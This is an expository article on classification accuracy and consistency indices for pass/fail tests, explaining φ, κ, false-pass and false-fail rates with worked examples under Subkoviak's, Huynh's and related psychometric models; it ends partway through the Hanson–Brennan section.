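# Classification accuracy and consistency indices for pass/fail decisions

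## Accuracy and consistency of pass/fail decisions

Classification accuracy and classification consistency measure how well a test sorts people into pass and fail groups. Accuracy is the share of examinees whose result matches the one their true level on the test would give. Consistency is the share who would get the same result if they sat the test again. Psychometricians, the statisticians of testing, estimate both for professional licensing examinations, school graduation tests and other tests with a pass mark. The same calculations also work for other scores compared with a threshold, such as an AI model's score on a test for a dangerous capability.

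The subject grew out of a change in what schools wanted from tests. Older test theory served mainly to rank people. According to Lee and Harris (2025) in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, work on the precision of classifications followed Robert Glaser's 1963 proposal to read a score against a fixed standard, regardless of how other examinees did. By the early 1970s, pupils in some American schools were working through a sequence of units at their own pace, with a short test to decide who went on and who got remedial work. In *Toward an Integration of Theory and Method for Criterion-Referenced Tests*, presented in 1972, Hambleton and Novick argued that such tests need to put each pupil on the correct side of the pass mark, and that the pupil's exact level hardly matters.

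### Scores and error

An examinee's observed score, which is the score from one sitting of a test, would usually be different on another sitting. Traub and Rowley (1991) give a table of examinees' scores on two forms (versions with their own questions) of a 30-item multiple-choice mathematics test. Three examinees scored 26 on both forms, but several who scored 6 on the first form scored 12 or 13 on the second. With a pass mark of 10, the examinees whose scores rose from 6 to 12 or 13 would have failed the first form and passed the second.

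An examinee's true score is the average they would get over all possible repetitions of the test, so nobody ever observes it. Lee and Harris stress that this is a definition, and they caution against picturing the true score as a hidden quantity that captures what the person really knows. It also depends on what counts as a repetition, which psychometricians call a replication. If replications use new questions but always take place on the same morning, luck in the choice of questions is error, while a headache that lasts all morning is part of the true score. If replications also range over different days, the headache becomes error too. Lee and Harris say that no definition of replication is right for every test, and that the choice should depend on how people will use the scores.

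Measurement error is the gap between the two scores:

observed score = true score + error

By definition, an examinee's measurement errors average out to zero over replications. A fault that pushes scores in the same direction every time, such as wording so difficult that a mathematics test partly measures reading, therefore shifts the true score rather than counting as measurement error.

The pass mark is the observed score at or above which an examinee passes. The true pass mark is the corresponding point on the true-score scale. Testing programmes typically set the two to the same value, though Lee and Harris point out that the theory does not require this.

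### A 20-item test

To get from scores to decisions one needs to know how far an examinee's observed score is likely to stray from the true score. The simplest answer is the binomial error model. Imagine a very large pool of questions, of which a given examinee can answer a proportion π (here just a symbol for that proportion). The test is a random draw of n questions from the pool. The number of correct answers then behaves like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability π, and the probability of a score of exactly x is

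Pr(X = x) = C(n, x) · π^x · (1 − π)^(n − x)

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose which x of the n questions the examinee gets right. The only source of error in this model is which questions come up. It has no bad days and no careless markers.

Suppose an examinee who can answer 60% of the item pool takes a 20-item test with a pass mark of 14. There are 38,760 ways to get 14 items right out of 20, so the probability of scoring exactly 14 is 38,760 × 0.6^14 × 0.4^6, or 0.124. The same formula gives 0.075 for a score of 15, 0.035 for 16, 0.012 for 17, 0.003 for 18 and almost nothing for 19 or 20. The total probability of passing is 0.250, even though the examinee's true proportion is ten percentage points below the 70% needed to pass.

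Suppose five examinees take this test, with true proportions of 0.50, 0.60, 0.65, 0.80 and 0.90. The true pass mark is 0.70, so the first three should fail and the last two should pass.

| True proportion | Chance of passing, p | Chance of the same result twice, p² + (1 − p)² | Chance of the correct result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.058 | 0.891 | 0.942 |
| 0.60 | 0.250 | 0.625 | 0.750 |
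| 0.65 | 0.417 | 0.514 | 0.583 |
| 0.80 | 0.913 | 0.841 | 0.913 |
| 0.90 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.998 |
| Average | 0.527 | 0.773 | 0.837 |

The third column is based on the assumption, shared by most methods in this field, that the two sittings are independent once the true score is fixed. An examinee who passes with probability p therefore passes twice with probability p² and fails twice with probability (1 − p)².

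### First result against second result

Consistency comes from a table that sets the result of one sitting against the result of another. Averaging p² over the five examinees gives the share who pass both times, averaging (1 − p)² gives the share who fail both times, and averaging p(1 − p) gives each of the two mixed cells. (Last digits can differ by one because of rounding.)

| | Second sitting: pass | Second sitting: fail | Total |
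| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **First sitting: pass** | 0.414 | 0.113 | 0.527 |
| **First sitting: fail** | 0.113 | 0.360 | 0.473 |

Classification consistency, written φ and also known as the agreement index, is the sum of the two cells where the results agree:

φ = Pr(pass both times) + Pr(fail both times)

Here φ is about 0.77, which is also the average of the third column in the earlier table: (0.891 + 0.625 + 0.514 + 0.841 + 0.996) / 5 = 0.773. So if all five examinees took a second form of the test, we should expect a little more than one of them to get a different result.

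Some of that agreement would arise even if the test measured nothing. Suppose each sitting passed 52.7% of people at random. Two random results would then agree with probability 0.527² + 0.473² = 0.501. Kappa (κ), a coefficient that Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, removes this chance agreement, φc, and rescales what is left so that perfect consistency equals 1:

κ = (φ − φc) / (1 − φc) = (0.773 − 0.501) / (1 − 0.501) ≈ 0.55

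The test achieves a little over half of the possible improvement over chance agreement, as measured by kappa. Kappa is meaningful only for a group. Lee, Hanson and Brennan (2000), in *Procedures for Computing Classification Consistency and Accuracy Indices with Multiple Categories*, note that for a single true score, chance agreement is p² + (1 − p)², the same as the consistency, so no agreement beyond chance remains.

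### True status against observed result

An examinee can get the same wrong result on both sittings. The examinee with a true proportion of 0.65 should fail, but passes both sittings with probability 0.417², or about 0.17, and φ includes this outcome as a consistent decision. Measuring accuracy requires a different table, which compares the result of one sitting with true status instead of with the result of a second sitting.

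| | Observed: fail | Observed: pass | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **True score below the true pass mark** | 0.455 | 0.145 | 0.600 |
| **True score at or above it** | 0.018 | 0.382 | 0.400 |

Classification accuracy, γ, is again the sum of the two cells that agree:

γ = Pr(truly below and fails) + Pr(truly at or above and passes)

In the example γ = 0.455 + 0.382 = 0.837, or about 0.84. The other two cells are the errors. A false pass is a pass by someone whose true score is below the true pass mark, and a false fail is a failure by someone whose true score is at or above it:

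false-pass rate = Pr(truly below and passes) = (0.058 + 0.250 + 0.417) / 5 = 0.145

false-fail rate = Pr(truly at or above and fails) = (0.087 + 0.002) / 5 = 0.018

The three quantities add up to 1. The literature mostly calls the errors false positives and false negatives. Both error rates are shares of everyone who sat the test, which makes them easy to misread. The false-pass rate here is 0.145, but only three of the five examinees should have failed, and their chance of passing averages 24%. Just over a quarter of all passes on this test go to people who should have failed.

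False passes outnumber false fails by eight to one here because of the group, not the test. Two of the examinees who should fail are just below the mark, at 0.60 and 0.65, and nobody is just above it. Replacing the examinee at 0.80 with one at 0.72 would make false fails common.

Accuracy is also higher than consistency, as it usually is, because consistency compares two results that both contain error, while accuracy compares one such result with the examinee's true classification. If an examinee's result is wrong with probability e, two results disagree when exactly one is wrong, which has probability 2e(1 − e). For small e, this is nearly twice e.

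In *Standard Setting, Cut-Scores, and Incorrect Decisions*, James and Stone discuss what to call wrong pass/fail decisions, and Gregory Stone argues that there are none. He says a panel defines the standard as a body of content, so anyone who disagrees with the outcome is disagreeing with the panel's judgement, and no calculation can settle that. He adds that one test score is a poor stand-in for competence and should rarely decide a job or a diploma alone. The second point seems right, and γ is no evidence against it, because a false pass is false relative to the examinee's true score on this test, however well the test measures competence. The first point goes too far, because candidates who would fail with one set of questions and pass with another have a fair complaint even if everyone agrees about the standard.

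A single figure for γ also gives the two errors equal weight, although one is often worse than the other. Hambleton and Novick give an example in which wrongly passing a student is a loss of 8 units and wrongly failing one is a loss of 1. Given the test data, the student has an 85% probability of being above the standard. The expected loss is 8 × 0.15 = 1.2 for passing the student and 1 × 0.85 = 0.85 for failing them, so failing is the better decision even though the student has probably mastered the material. With these losses, a student should pass only if the probability of mastery exceeds about 89%. If a programme reports its false-pass and false-fail rates separately, readers can apply their own weights. Lee and Harris mention, but do not pursue, a different family of indices that penalises a mistake more heavily the further the examinee's score lies from the pass mark.

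### Why the reliability coefficient does not settle the matter

Test publishers have long summarised the quality of their scores in one number, the reliability coefficient. It is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from differences in true scores, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean:

reliability = variance of true scores / variance of observed scores

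In classical test theory, reliability is the correlation between scores on two parallel forms, which measure the same thing with equal precision. It ranges from 0, when differences in scores are entirely due to measurement error, to 1, when there is no error.

For the five examinees above, the true scores on the 20-item scale are 10, 12, 13, 16 and 18, with a variance of 8.16. Under the binomial model, each examinee's error variance is 20π(1 − π), which averages 3.87 across the group. The observed variance is the sum of these two values, so the reliability is 8.16 / 12.03, or 0.68. We can use the binomial model to check whether higher reliability means better decisions by changing first the pass mark and then the group while keeping the test the same.

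| Group and pass mark | Reliability | γ | φ | κ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The five examinees, pass mark 14 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| The same five, pass mark 8 (true pass mark 0.40) | 0.68 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.08 |
| True proportions 0.05, 0.10, 0.65, 0.65 and 0.70, pass mark 14 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.29 |

Lowering the pass mark from 14 to 8 does not change the reliability, because the reliability formula does not include the pass mark, but it reduces the error rate from 16% to 3%. All five examinees now have true scores high enough to pass, and only the weakest has much chance of failing.

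The reliability of 0.91 in the last row looks excellent, but the decisions are worse than in either of the other cases. Two very weak examinees raise the coefficient by widening the spread of true scores, but they were never going to pass. The other three are at or just below the pass mark, where 20 questions can classify them little better than chance. Reliability measures how well a test separates people across the whole range of a group. Pass/fail errors happen near the pass mark, so they depend on the amount of measurement error there and the number of examinees near it.

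Kappa needs similar care. In the second row it drops to 0.08, even though 94% of results would repeat. Nearly everybody passes, so chance alone would produce 94% agreement, and the test has almost no room to do better. A low κ beside a high φ often means that the pass rate is very high or very low, and either index alone can mislead readers.

### What programmes should report, and why few retest

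The main professional guidance in the United States is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) publishes jointly with the American Psychological Association (APA) and the American Educational Research Association (AERA). The latest edition on the sponsors' download page, AERA, APA and NCME's *Open Access files*, dates from 2014. Under its Standard 2.16, any programme whose test sorts people into categories should estimate the percentage of examinees who would land in the same category on two "replications of the procedure". Standard 2.15 in the 1999 edition, which Lee and colleagues quote, is almost the same but uses "applications" instead of "replications". A revision is under way, and the sponsors announced the committee's members in AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards*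 (2024).

The percentage in Standard 2.16 is φ. The 2014 edition also explains accuracy and notes that it can be calculated, but the numbered standard covers only consistency, so a programme could comply without publishing a false-pass rate. Standard 2.14 calls for the standard error of measurement (the typical size of the error, in score points) near each pass mark. According to the commentary on Standard 2.16, converting that figure into a percentage of consistent or accurate decisions requires strong assumptions about how errors and true scores are distributed.

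The direct way to find φ is to give the same group two parallel forms and count the proportion of people who land in the same category both times. Lee and Harris credit this procedure to a 1973 paper by Hambleton and Novick. It needs hardly any statistical theory, but the investigator has to decide what counts as a replication. Two forms given on one day capture luck in the choice of questions, and two forms given some days apart also capture day-to-day changes in the examinees. Giving the same form twice captures those changes but not luck in the choice of questions, and people may remember their earlier answers.

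The commentary in the *Standards* favours this direct approach where test security and adequate samples allow it, provided that what the test measures has not changed between the two tests. Those conditions are hard to meet. Retesting doubles the testing time and requires a second form of equal difficulty. Examinees may tire during the second test or benefit from practice on the first. A gap long enough for them to recover may also give those who did badly time to study, and then a changed result reflects learning instead of error. Lee and colleagues say such data are seldom available in practice. Even a perfect retest would yield only φ and κ, since both scores contain error and examinees' true status is never observed.

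Most programmes therefore have one score per examinee and must estimate what a second would have been. A statistical model can do this, as the binomial model did for the five examinees, but that calculation used their true proportions, which are unknown in practice. The single-administration methods differ largely in how they estimate true scores from observed scores. Subkoviak's 1976 method estimates them one examinee at a time.

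## Subkoviak's estimate, one examinee at a time

Michael Subkoviak published his method in 1976, in *Estimating Reliability From a Single Administration of a Criterion-Referenced Test*. It needs little more than the number of questions each examinee answered correctly, and it works whatever the spread of true scores in the group. The calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate the examinee's true proportion, π, from the observed score.
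2. Use the binomial model to find p, the chance that someone with that true proportion reaches the pass mark.
3. Add the chance of passing twice to the chance of failing twice: p² + (1 − p)².
4. Do the same for every examinee and average the results. The average is the estimate of φ.

The steps after step 1 use the same arithmetic as for the five examinees, whose true proportions were known, and κ is calculated the same way. Only step 1 is difficult, and Subkoviak suggested two estimates for it.

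The obvious estimate of an examinee's true proportion correct is the raw proportion correct. An examinee with 13 correct answers on the 20-item test, where the pass mark is 14, has a raw proportion of 0.65, the same as the true proportion of one of those five. With this estimate, the chance of passing is again 0.417 and the chance of the same result twice is 0.514, slightly above the 0.5 for a coin toss.

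Subkoviak's alternative was a regressed estimate that Truman Kelley set out in a 1947 statistics book. A score well above the group's average probably owes something to luck, so Kelley's formula pulls it back towards the average, and pulls harder when the test is less reliable:

estimate = reliability × raw proportion + (1 − reliability) × group mean

If the group averages 10 out of 20 and the reliability is 0.714, the examinee's estimate is 0.714 × 0.65 + 0.286 × 0.50 = 0.607. The chance of passing falls to 0.271, and the chance of getting the same result twice rises to 0.605 because the estimate is now further below the pass mark. For somebody in the same group with 16 correct, the raw proportion of 0.80 gives a consistency of 0.841. Kelley's formula lowers that estimate to 0.714, just above the pass mark, so the consistency falls to 0.553.

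### Estimates in place of true scores

Neither estimate equals the true proportion, and averaging over examinees does not cancel the errors. If everyone in a group has a true proportion of 0.65, the true φ is 0.514, close to its minimum of 0.5. The observed scores will still vary, and with raw proportions an examinee who scores 10 gets an estimated φ of 0.891, while one who scores 16 gets 0.841. Almost every error in the estimated proportion raises the estimated φ, so the average is too high.

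In a more realistic group, raw proportions are too spread out and Kelley's estimates are not spread out enough. At a reliability of 0.714, error makes the variance of the raw proportions 1.4 times the true variance, while Kelley's formula shrinks the variance to only 0.714 of the true value. If the pass mark is near the middle of the group, raw proportions therefore put too few examinees close to it, and Kelley's estimates put too many there. If the pass mark is far out in the tail, raw proportions put too many examinees close to it and Kelley's estimates too few.

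Algina and Noe documented the pattern in 1978, in *A Study of the Accuracy of Subkoviak's Single-Administration Estimate of the Coefficient of Agreement*, by simulating tests of 5, 10 and 20 items. When the pass mark was near the group's mean, raw proportions overestimated φ and regressed estimates underestimated it. Later accounts of their results disagree on which did better. Spray and Welch (1987), in *Effects of Item Difficulty Heterogeneity on the Estimation of True-Score and Classification*, report that the regressed estimates were less biased, especially near the mean. Wan, Brennan and Lee (2007), in *Estimating Classification Consistency for Complex Assessments*, report that regressing generally left the bias as large as before and often just changed its sign. Algina and Noe also suggested averaging the two estimates, but did not try it.

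A principled compromise came from Brennan and Lee (2006), in *Correcting for Bias in Single-Administration Decision Consistency Indexes*. They looked for the amount of shrinkage that gives the estimates the same variance as the true scores. True-score variance is the reliability times the observed variance, and multiplying every deviation from the mean by a constant multiplies the variance by the square of that constant. The right constant is therefore the square root of the reliability:

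estimate = √reliability × raw proportion + (1 − √reliability) × group mean

For the examinee with 13 correct, √0.714 is 0.845 and the estimate is 0.627. The chance of passing is then 0.334 and the consistency is 0.555, which is between the two earlier answers.

To see how much this matters for a whole group, Brennan and Lee used a 20-item test whose scores follow a known model exactly, so the true φ and κ can be calculated. The group's mean was 10 and the reliability was 0.714, as in the example above.

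| Pass mark and index | True value | Raw proportion | Kelley's estimate | Brennan–Lee estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12, φ | 0.775 | 0.802 | 0.749 | 0.776 |
| 15, φ | 0.867 | 0.868 | 0.872 | 0.866 |
| 18, φ | 0.966 | 0.952 | 0.980 | 0.966 |
| 12, κ | 0.514 | 0.581 | 0.445 | 0.515 |
| 15, κ | 0.444 | 0.539 | 0.342 | 0.443 |
| 18, κ | 0.277 | 0.443 | 0.131 | 0.268 |

The errors in φ are under three percentage points here, which many programmes could accept, but the errors in κ are much larger. At a pass mark of 18, a programme using raw proportions would report a κ of 0.44 when the true value is 0.28, and one using Kelley's formula would report 0.13.

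These conditions favoured the correction, since the artificial data met every assumption of the binomial model. Wan and colleagues tested it under harder conditions. They generated answers from item response models (which give each question its own difficulty), with settings based on the American bar examination, and mixed right/wrong questions with questions graded from 0 to 4. On the shortest tests, with 25 right/wrong and 2 graded questions, raw proportions overestimated φ by as much as 0.08 when the pass mark was near the mean. On tests with 200 right/wrong and 10 graded questions, the error was around 0.01. The correction removed most of the bias on the short tests, and reductions by a factor of 20 were not uncommon for κ. However, it made the estimates vary slightly more from sample to sample. For pass marks far from the mean, where the raw φ had little bias, the corrected φ was slightly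 less accurate overall than the raw one.

Subkoviak's estimate also requires choosing a reliability coefficient. Brennan and Lee recommend KR-21 and advise against the more familiar KR-20. Unlike KR-20, KR-21 counts the luck of drawing an easy or hard set of questions as error. That luck doesn't affect how examinees rank against each other, but it can push them over or under a fixed pass mark.

### One probability for every question

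Step 2 uses a single probability of success for all the questions an examinee answers. On a real test some questions are much harder than others. If the questions are a fresh random draw each time, the binomial model still holds for each examinee, because luck in drawing easy or hard questions is part of the error. But test developers usually build each new form to the same mix of difficulties, and then the binomial model overstates the error. For an examinee whose chance of success on question j is π_j, with an average of π over n questions, the error variance is

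nπ(1 − π) − Σ(π_j − π)²

The first term is the binomial variance. The second grows with the differences between questions, so a real retest on a matched form would be more consistent than Subkoviak's method predicts.

Spray and Welch tested how much this matters. They worked at ACT, the testing company, on proficiency exams for people who had learned a subject mainly on the job, such as nurses. These exams cover varied content, and nobody expected the questions to be equally hard. They used the answers of 509 examinees to fit a curve for each question, relating the chance of a correct answer to the examinee's score on the rest of the exam. They could then calculate φ with a different probability for each question and compare the result with that of the ordinary method.

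On a set of 8 questions with a pass mark of 5, the question-by-question calculation gave 0.805, raw proportions gave 0.790 and regressed estimates gave 0.777. On a set of 52 questions used to sort people into three categories, the same methods gave 0.660, 0.670 and 0.597. Raw proportions came close to the question-by-question result both times, but the true φ was unknown, so Spray and Welch ran a simulation. They built a 20-question test from the 10 easiest and 10 hardest questions, judged by their fitted curves. An average examinee's chance of answering correctly ranged from 0.51 on the hardest question to 0.97 on the easiest, and the weakest examinee's ranged from 0.14 to 0.92.

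With a pass mark of 15, close to the group's mean, the true φ was 0.619. Raw proportions overestimated it by 0.082, and regressed estimates underestimated it by 0.071. These errors are large, but the simulated test's reliability was only about 0.28, which makes any estimate of true scores poor. Algina and Noe found errors in the same directions with questions of equal difficulty. The mean of the two estimates was within 0.01 of the true φ for every pass mark from 14 to 17, and too low by up to 0.04 outside that range.

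Spray and Welch concluded that unequal difficulty raises the true φ slightly and does not seriously harm the estimates. The formula above suggests why. Differences between questions reduce the error variance by only about 13% for their average examinee, although by about a third for the weakest. The abstract of the journal version, *Estimation of Classification Consistency When the Probability of a Correct Response Varies* (Spray and Welch, 1990), reports no effect at all. That seems a little strong, because the simulation had no comparison test with equally hard questions, and the regressed estimates were off by more than twice as much as in Algina and Noe's study.

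Recent data from a real exam also suggest a small underestimate. Lee, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Investigation of Various Reliability Statistics*, split an exam covering three content areas into two matched forms of 31 questions each. Of 3,000 examinees, 76.7% got the same result on both forms. Two models that use binomial errors and ignore the content areas gave estimates between 74.4% and 75.4%. Unlike Subkoviak's method, both models also fit a distribution of true scores. Everyone answered both forms in one session, so the comparison doesn't reflect day-to-day changes in performance.

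### Graded answers, composites and accuracy

The binomial model also has no place for an essay marked from 0 to 3. Lee (2005), in *Classification Consistency and Accuracy Under the Compound Multinomial Model*, extended Subkoviak's method to such questions by replacing the single proportion π with one proportion for each possible mark. If π_0, π_1, π_2 and π_3 are the proportions of questions in the pool on which an examinee would get 0, 1, 2 and 3 points, then on a test of n questions the probability of getting 0 points x_0 times, 1 point x_1 times and so on is

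n! / (x_0! x_1! x_2! x_3!) · π_0^x_0 · π_1^x_1 · π_2^x_2 · π_3^x_3

This is the multinomial distribution, which reduces to the binomial when there are only two possible marks. Several combinations of marks can give the same total, so the probability of a total score is the sum of the probabilities of those combinations. On seven questions, for example, a total of 18 can come from six 3s and a 0, from five 3s, a 2 and a 1, or from four 3s and three 2s.

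Suppose the pass mark is 18 and an examinee scores 17, with four 3s, two 2s and a 1. Those raw proportions give a 0.42 chance of passing a retest and a consistency of 0.51. Another examinee reaches 17 with five 3s, a 2 and a 0, and has a 0.47 chance of passing. Examinees with the same total can thus have different chances, which never happens when all questions are scored right or wrong. Raw proportions can also be unrealistic on short tests. The first examinee never scored 0, so the model gives them no chance of a 0 on any retest question. The Brennan–Lee correction fixes this by mixing in the group's proportions.

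Many exams combine several kinds of question or take a fixed number from each content area. For these exams, Lee's compound multinomial model gives each set of questions its own proportions and assumes that, for a given examinee, errors in one set are unrelated to errors in another. The probability of any combination of set scores is then the product of the separate probabilities. The sets can carry different weights in the total score.

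Brennan and Wan (2004), in *A Bootstrap Procedure for Estimating Decision Consistency for Single-Administration Complex Assessments*, give a simpler way to get much the same answer. Their program simulates retests by drawing at random from the examinee's own question scores, with replacement and separately within each section. It then applies the exam's actual scoring rules to each retest, however complicated they are. With enough draws, the result matches the binomial or multinomial one. The method doesn't work if a section has only one question, because every draw is then the same.

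Brennan and Wan also noticed an ambiguity in step 3. Once the examinee with 13 correct has failed, a second result agrees with the first only if it is also a fail. On that view, the chance of a consistent decision is the examinee's chance of failing, 0.583, rather than the 0.514 from comparing two imaginary sittings.

Subkoviak estimated only consistency. Lee added accuracy by also using the estimated true proportion to decide which side of the true pass mark the examinee belongs on. The examinee with 13 correct has an estimate of 0.65, below 0.70, so the correct result is a fail and the chance of getting it is 0.583. Brennan and Wan had called this same number a consistency. With raw proportions, the accuracy estimate treats the examinee's actual result as correct and gives the probability that it would recur.

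With the corrected estimate, an examinee's observed result and estimated true status can differ. In the group with a mean of 10, an examinee who passes with 14 correct has a corrected proportion of 0.669 and so counts as truly below the mark. The correction matters most for the balance between the two kinds of error. Lee applied the compound model to 4,178 tenth-grade students who took a state science test with 40 right/wrong and 7 graded questions, using three cut scores to sort them into four categories. The correction hardly changed accuracy (0.805 to 0.800), but it raised the estimated share of students placed too high from 9.6% to 11.4% and lowered the share placed too low from 9.9% to 8.6%.

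Lee recommends the corrected estimate for group figures and the raw proportion for individual examinees, because the raw proportion is an unbiased estimate of a person's true proportion. The individual consistency estimate based on it can still be biased, although Lee suggests otherwise. For example, an examinee with exactly a 50% chance of passing has a consistency of 0.5, the minimum, so any error in the estimated proportion makes the estimated consistency too high.

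Lee's accuracy estimate also treats it as certain which side of the true pass mark each examinee is on, whichever proportion is used. The examinee with 13 correct counts as someone who should fail, but a person with a true proportion of 0.70, who should pass, scores exactly 13 about one time in six. The chance that this examinee should pass depends on how common true proportions of 0.70 and above are in the group, which Subkoviak's approach does not estimate.

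## Huynh and Hanson–Brennan models of the group's true scores

Huynh Huynh's *Reliability of Decisions in Domain-Referenced Testing* appeared in the same 1976 issue of the *Journal of Educational Measurement* as Subkoviak's paper. Huynh also estimated φ and κ from a single sitting, but he estimated the distribution of true proportions across the whole group rather than each person's true proportion. He then used that distribution to calculate the results expected if the group sat the test twice. Brennan and Wan classify single-administration methods for right/wrong questions by whether they assume a form for the distribution of true scores.

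The assumption makes it possible to estimate how many of the people with a given score truly belong above the pass mark, which Subkoviak's approach does not do. If the assumption is wrong, these estimates can be badly wrong too.

### The beta-binomial model

Huynh kept the binomial error model for each examinee and assumed that true proportions in the group follow a beta distribution. This is a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, a and b:

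g(π) = π^(a − 1) · (1 − π)^(b − 1) / B(a, b)

Here B(a, b) is the constant that makes the area under the curve equal 1. With a = b = 1 the curve is flat, so all true proportions are equally common. With a = b = 4 the curve has a single hump centred on 0.5. With a = 8 and b = 4 the hump shifts towards higher proportions, and the mean is 0.67.

Averaging the binomial probabilities over this curve gives the distribution of observed scores on n questions:

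Pr(X = x) = C(n, x) · B(a + x, b + n − x) / B(a, b)

Statisticians call this the beta-binomial or negative hypergeometric distribution. There is no need to work out B for every score, because each probability follows from the one before:

Pr(X = x + 1) = Pr(X = x) · (n − x)(a + x) / [(x + 1)(b + n − x − 1)]

Brennan and Lee consider Huynh's recursive formulas, for one sitting and for two, his major contribution, since they made the calculation fairly easy.

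Fitting the model takes only the mean and variance of the observed scores. They give the reliability coefficient KR-21, which is formula 21 in a 1937 paper by Kuder and Richardson:

KR-21 = n/(n − 1) · [1 − mean · (n − mean) / (n · variance)]

If the beta-binomial model holds, KR-21 is exactly the test's reliability, and it equals n / (n + a + b). Solving for a and b gives

a + b = n / KR-21 − n

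a = (a + b) · mean / n

For the 20-item test with a mean of 10 and a reliability of 0.714, a + b = 20/0.714 − 20 = 8. Since the mean is half of 20, a = b = 4. Brennan and Lee used this model to get the true φ and κ against which they judged Subkoviak's estimates.

The indices are averages over the fitted curve. Write p(π) for the chance that someone with true proportion π passes, and π_c for the true pass mark. Then

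φ = ∫ [p(π)² + (1 − p(π))²] · g(π) dπ, from 0 to 1

false-pass rate = ∫ p(π) · g(π) dπ, from 0 to π_c

false-fail rate = ∫ (1 − p(π)) · g(π) dπ, from π_c to 1

and γ is 1 minus the two error rates. The arithmetic is the same as for the five examinees with known true proportions, except that the curve g(π) now supplies the weights.

The model also explains why Kelley's regressed estimates gave a biased φ. Under the beta-binomial model, the average true proportion of everyone who scores x is (a + x) / (a + b + n), which is equivalent to Kelley's formula. For 13 correct out of 20 it gives 17/28, or 0.607, as before. Kelley's estimate is therefore right on average, but the true proportions of people who score 13 vary around it. They follow a beta distribution with shape numbers 17 and 11 and a standard deviation of 0.09, so about 16% of these people are at or above 0.70 and should pass. Huynh's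 method accounts for this spread, which Subkoviak's ignores by assigning everyone who scores 13 the same true proportion.

Brennan and Lee repeated their comparison for a group that tends to score high, with a = 8, b = 4 and a reliability of 0.625. With a pass mark of 15 out of 20, Huynh's formulas give a φ of 0.729. Subkoviak's method gives 0.773 with raw proportions and 0.688 with Kelley's estimates, so both errors are larger than in the symmetric group. The Brennan–Lee correction is again within 0.001 of Huynh's value.

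Huynh (1979), in *Statistical Inference for two Reliability Indices in Mastery Testing*, supplied standard errors for φ and κ under his model, and used them to calculate confidence intervals and the number of examinees a reliability study needs. These standard errors measure how much the estimates would vary from one sample of examinees to another, assuming the beta-binomial model is correct.

### An exact example with four questions

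Suppose a test has four questions and a pass mark of 3, and true proportions in the group are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a = b = 1. The recursive formula then gives each score from 0 to 4 a probability of 0.20, so the pass rate is 0.40. The mean and variance of the scores are both 2, so KR-21 is 4/3 × (1 − 4/8) = 2/3, which matches 4 / (4 + 1 + 1).

Calculating φ requires the probability of each pair of scores on two sittings. Hanson (1991), in *Method of Moments Estimates for the Four-Parameter Beta Compound Binomial Model*, finds these probabilities when errors are binomial by treating the two sittings as one test of twice the length. Here that is an eight-question test, on which the nine possible totals are again equally likely, with probability 1/9 each.

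- A total of 6 can arise in C(8, 6) = 28 ways, and 16 of them put three correct answers in each half. The chance of scoring 3 and then 3 is 16/28 × 1/9 = 4/63.
- A total of 7 can arise in eight ways, and four of them have the single mistake in the first half. The chance of scoring 3 and then 4 is 4/8 × 1/9 = 1/18, and the chance of 4 and then 3 is the same.
- A total of 8 requires a perfect score twice, with probability 1/9.

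These add up to 2/7, or 0.286, which is the chance of passing both times. The other cells follow from this and the pass rate of 0.40 on each sitting.

| | Second sitting: pass | Second sitting: fail | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **First sitting: pass** | 0.286 | 0.114 | 0.400 |
| **First sitting: fail** | 0.114 | 0.486 | 0.600 |

So φ = 2/7 + 17/35 = 27/35, or 0.771. Chance agreement is 0.40² + 0.60² = 0.52, and κ = (27/35 − 0.52) / 0.48 = 11/21, or 0.524. Subkoviak's method with raw proportions would give a φ of 0.817 for the same scores. Part of the difference comes from examinees with 0 or 4 correct, whose raw proportions imply they would get the same score every time.

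For accuracy, set the true pass mark at 0.75. An examinee passes with three or four correct answers, so

p(π) = 4π³(1 − π) + π⁴ = 4π³ − 3π⁴

The curve g(π) equals 1 everywhere, and the integral of p(π) from 0 to t is t⁴ − 0.6t⁵. At t = 0.75 the integral is 0.316 − 0.142 = 0.174, which is the false-pass rate. At t = 1 it is 0.400, which is the overall pass rate. Examinees who pass and have a true proportion of 0.75 or more therefore make up 0.400 − 0.174 = 0.226 of the group. A quarter of the group has a true proportion that high, so the false-fail rate is 0.250 − 0.226 = 0.024, and γ = 1 − 0.174 − 0.024 = 0.802.

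More than 40% of the passes on this test are false. Among people who score 3 out of 4, 63% have a true proportion below 0.75, because the group has three times as many people below that level as above it. Even among those with a perfect score, 24% should have failed.

### Groups that do not follow the curve

Huynh's fit uses only the mean and the variance of the scores, and very different groups can share both. Take a class in which half the pupils have learned the unit and half have not. The true proportion is 0.789 for everyone in the first half and 0.211 for everyone in the second. On the same four questions, their scores also have a mean of 2 and a variance of 2. Huynh's method would fit the flat curve and report the figures just calculated, but the correct ones are different:

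| | Huynh's model | The divided class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| φ | 0.771 | 0.810 |
| κ | 0.524 | 0.610 |
| False-pass rate | 0.174 | 0.016 |
| False-fail rate | 0.024 | 0.099 |
| γ | 0.802 | 0.885 |

The model's estimate of φ is off by four percentage points. It is much further off on the error rates, overestimating false passes and underestimating false failures. False passes come from people just below 0.75, where the flat curve puts many people but this class has none. A school that relied on the model would worry about pupils moving on too early, when its real problem was holding back pupils who had learned the material.

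The example is extreme, but two distinct groups are plausible among people taking a test that decides who moves on to the next unit. In *A Cautionary Note on Estimating the Reliability of a Mastery Test*, Wilcox (1981) used real data to show that the beta-binomial model can fit poorly, and that this can seriously affect the estimated reliability of the decisions. He also showed that the fitting formulas can produce impossible values. For example, if a group's scores vary less than binomial errors alone would make them, KR-21 is negative, and so is a + b.

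### Hanson and Brennan's generalisation

Bradley Hanson and Robert Brennan loosened both of Huynh's assumptions in a 1990 paper, *An Investigation of Classification Consistency Indexes Estimated Under Alternative Strong True Score Models*. ("Strong" refers to the strength of the assumptions.)

For true scores they used a four-parameter beta distribution. It has the same two shape numbers, plus a lower limit L and an upper limit U:

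g(π) = (π − L)^(a − 1) · (U − π)^(b − 1) / [(U − L)^(a + b − 1) · B(a, b)], for π between L and U

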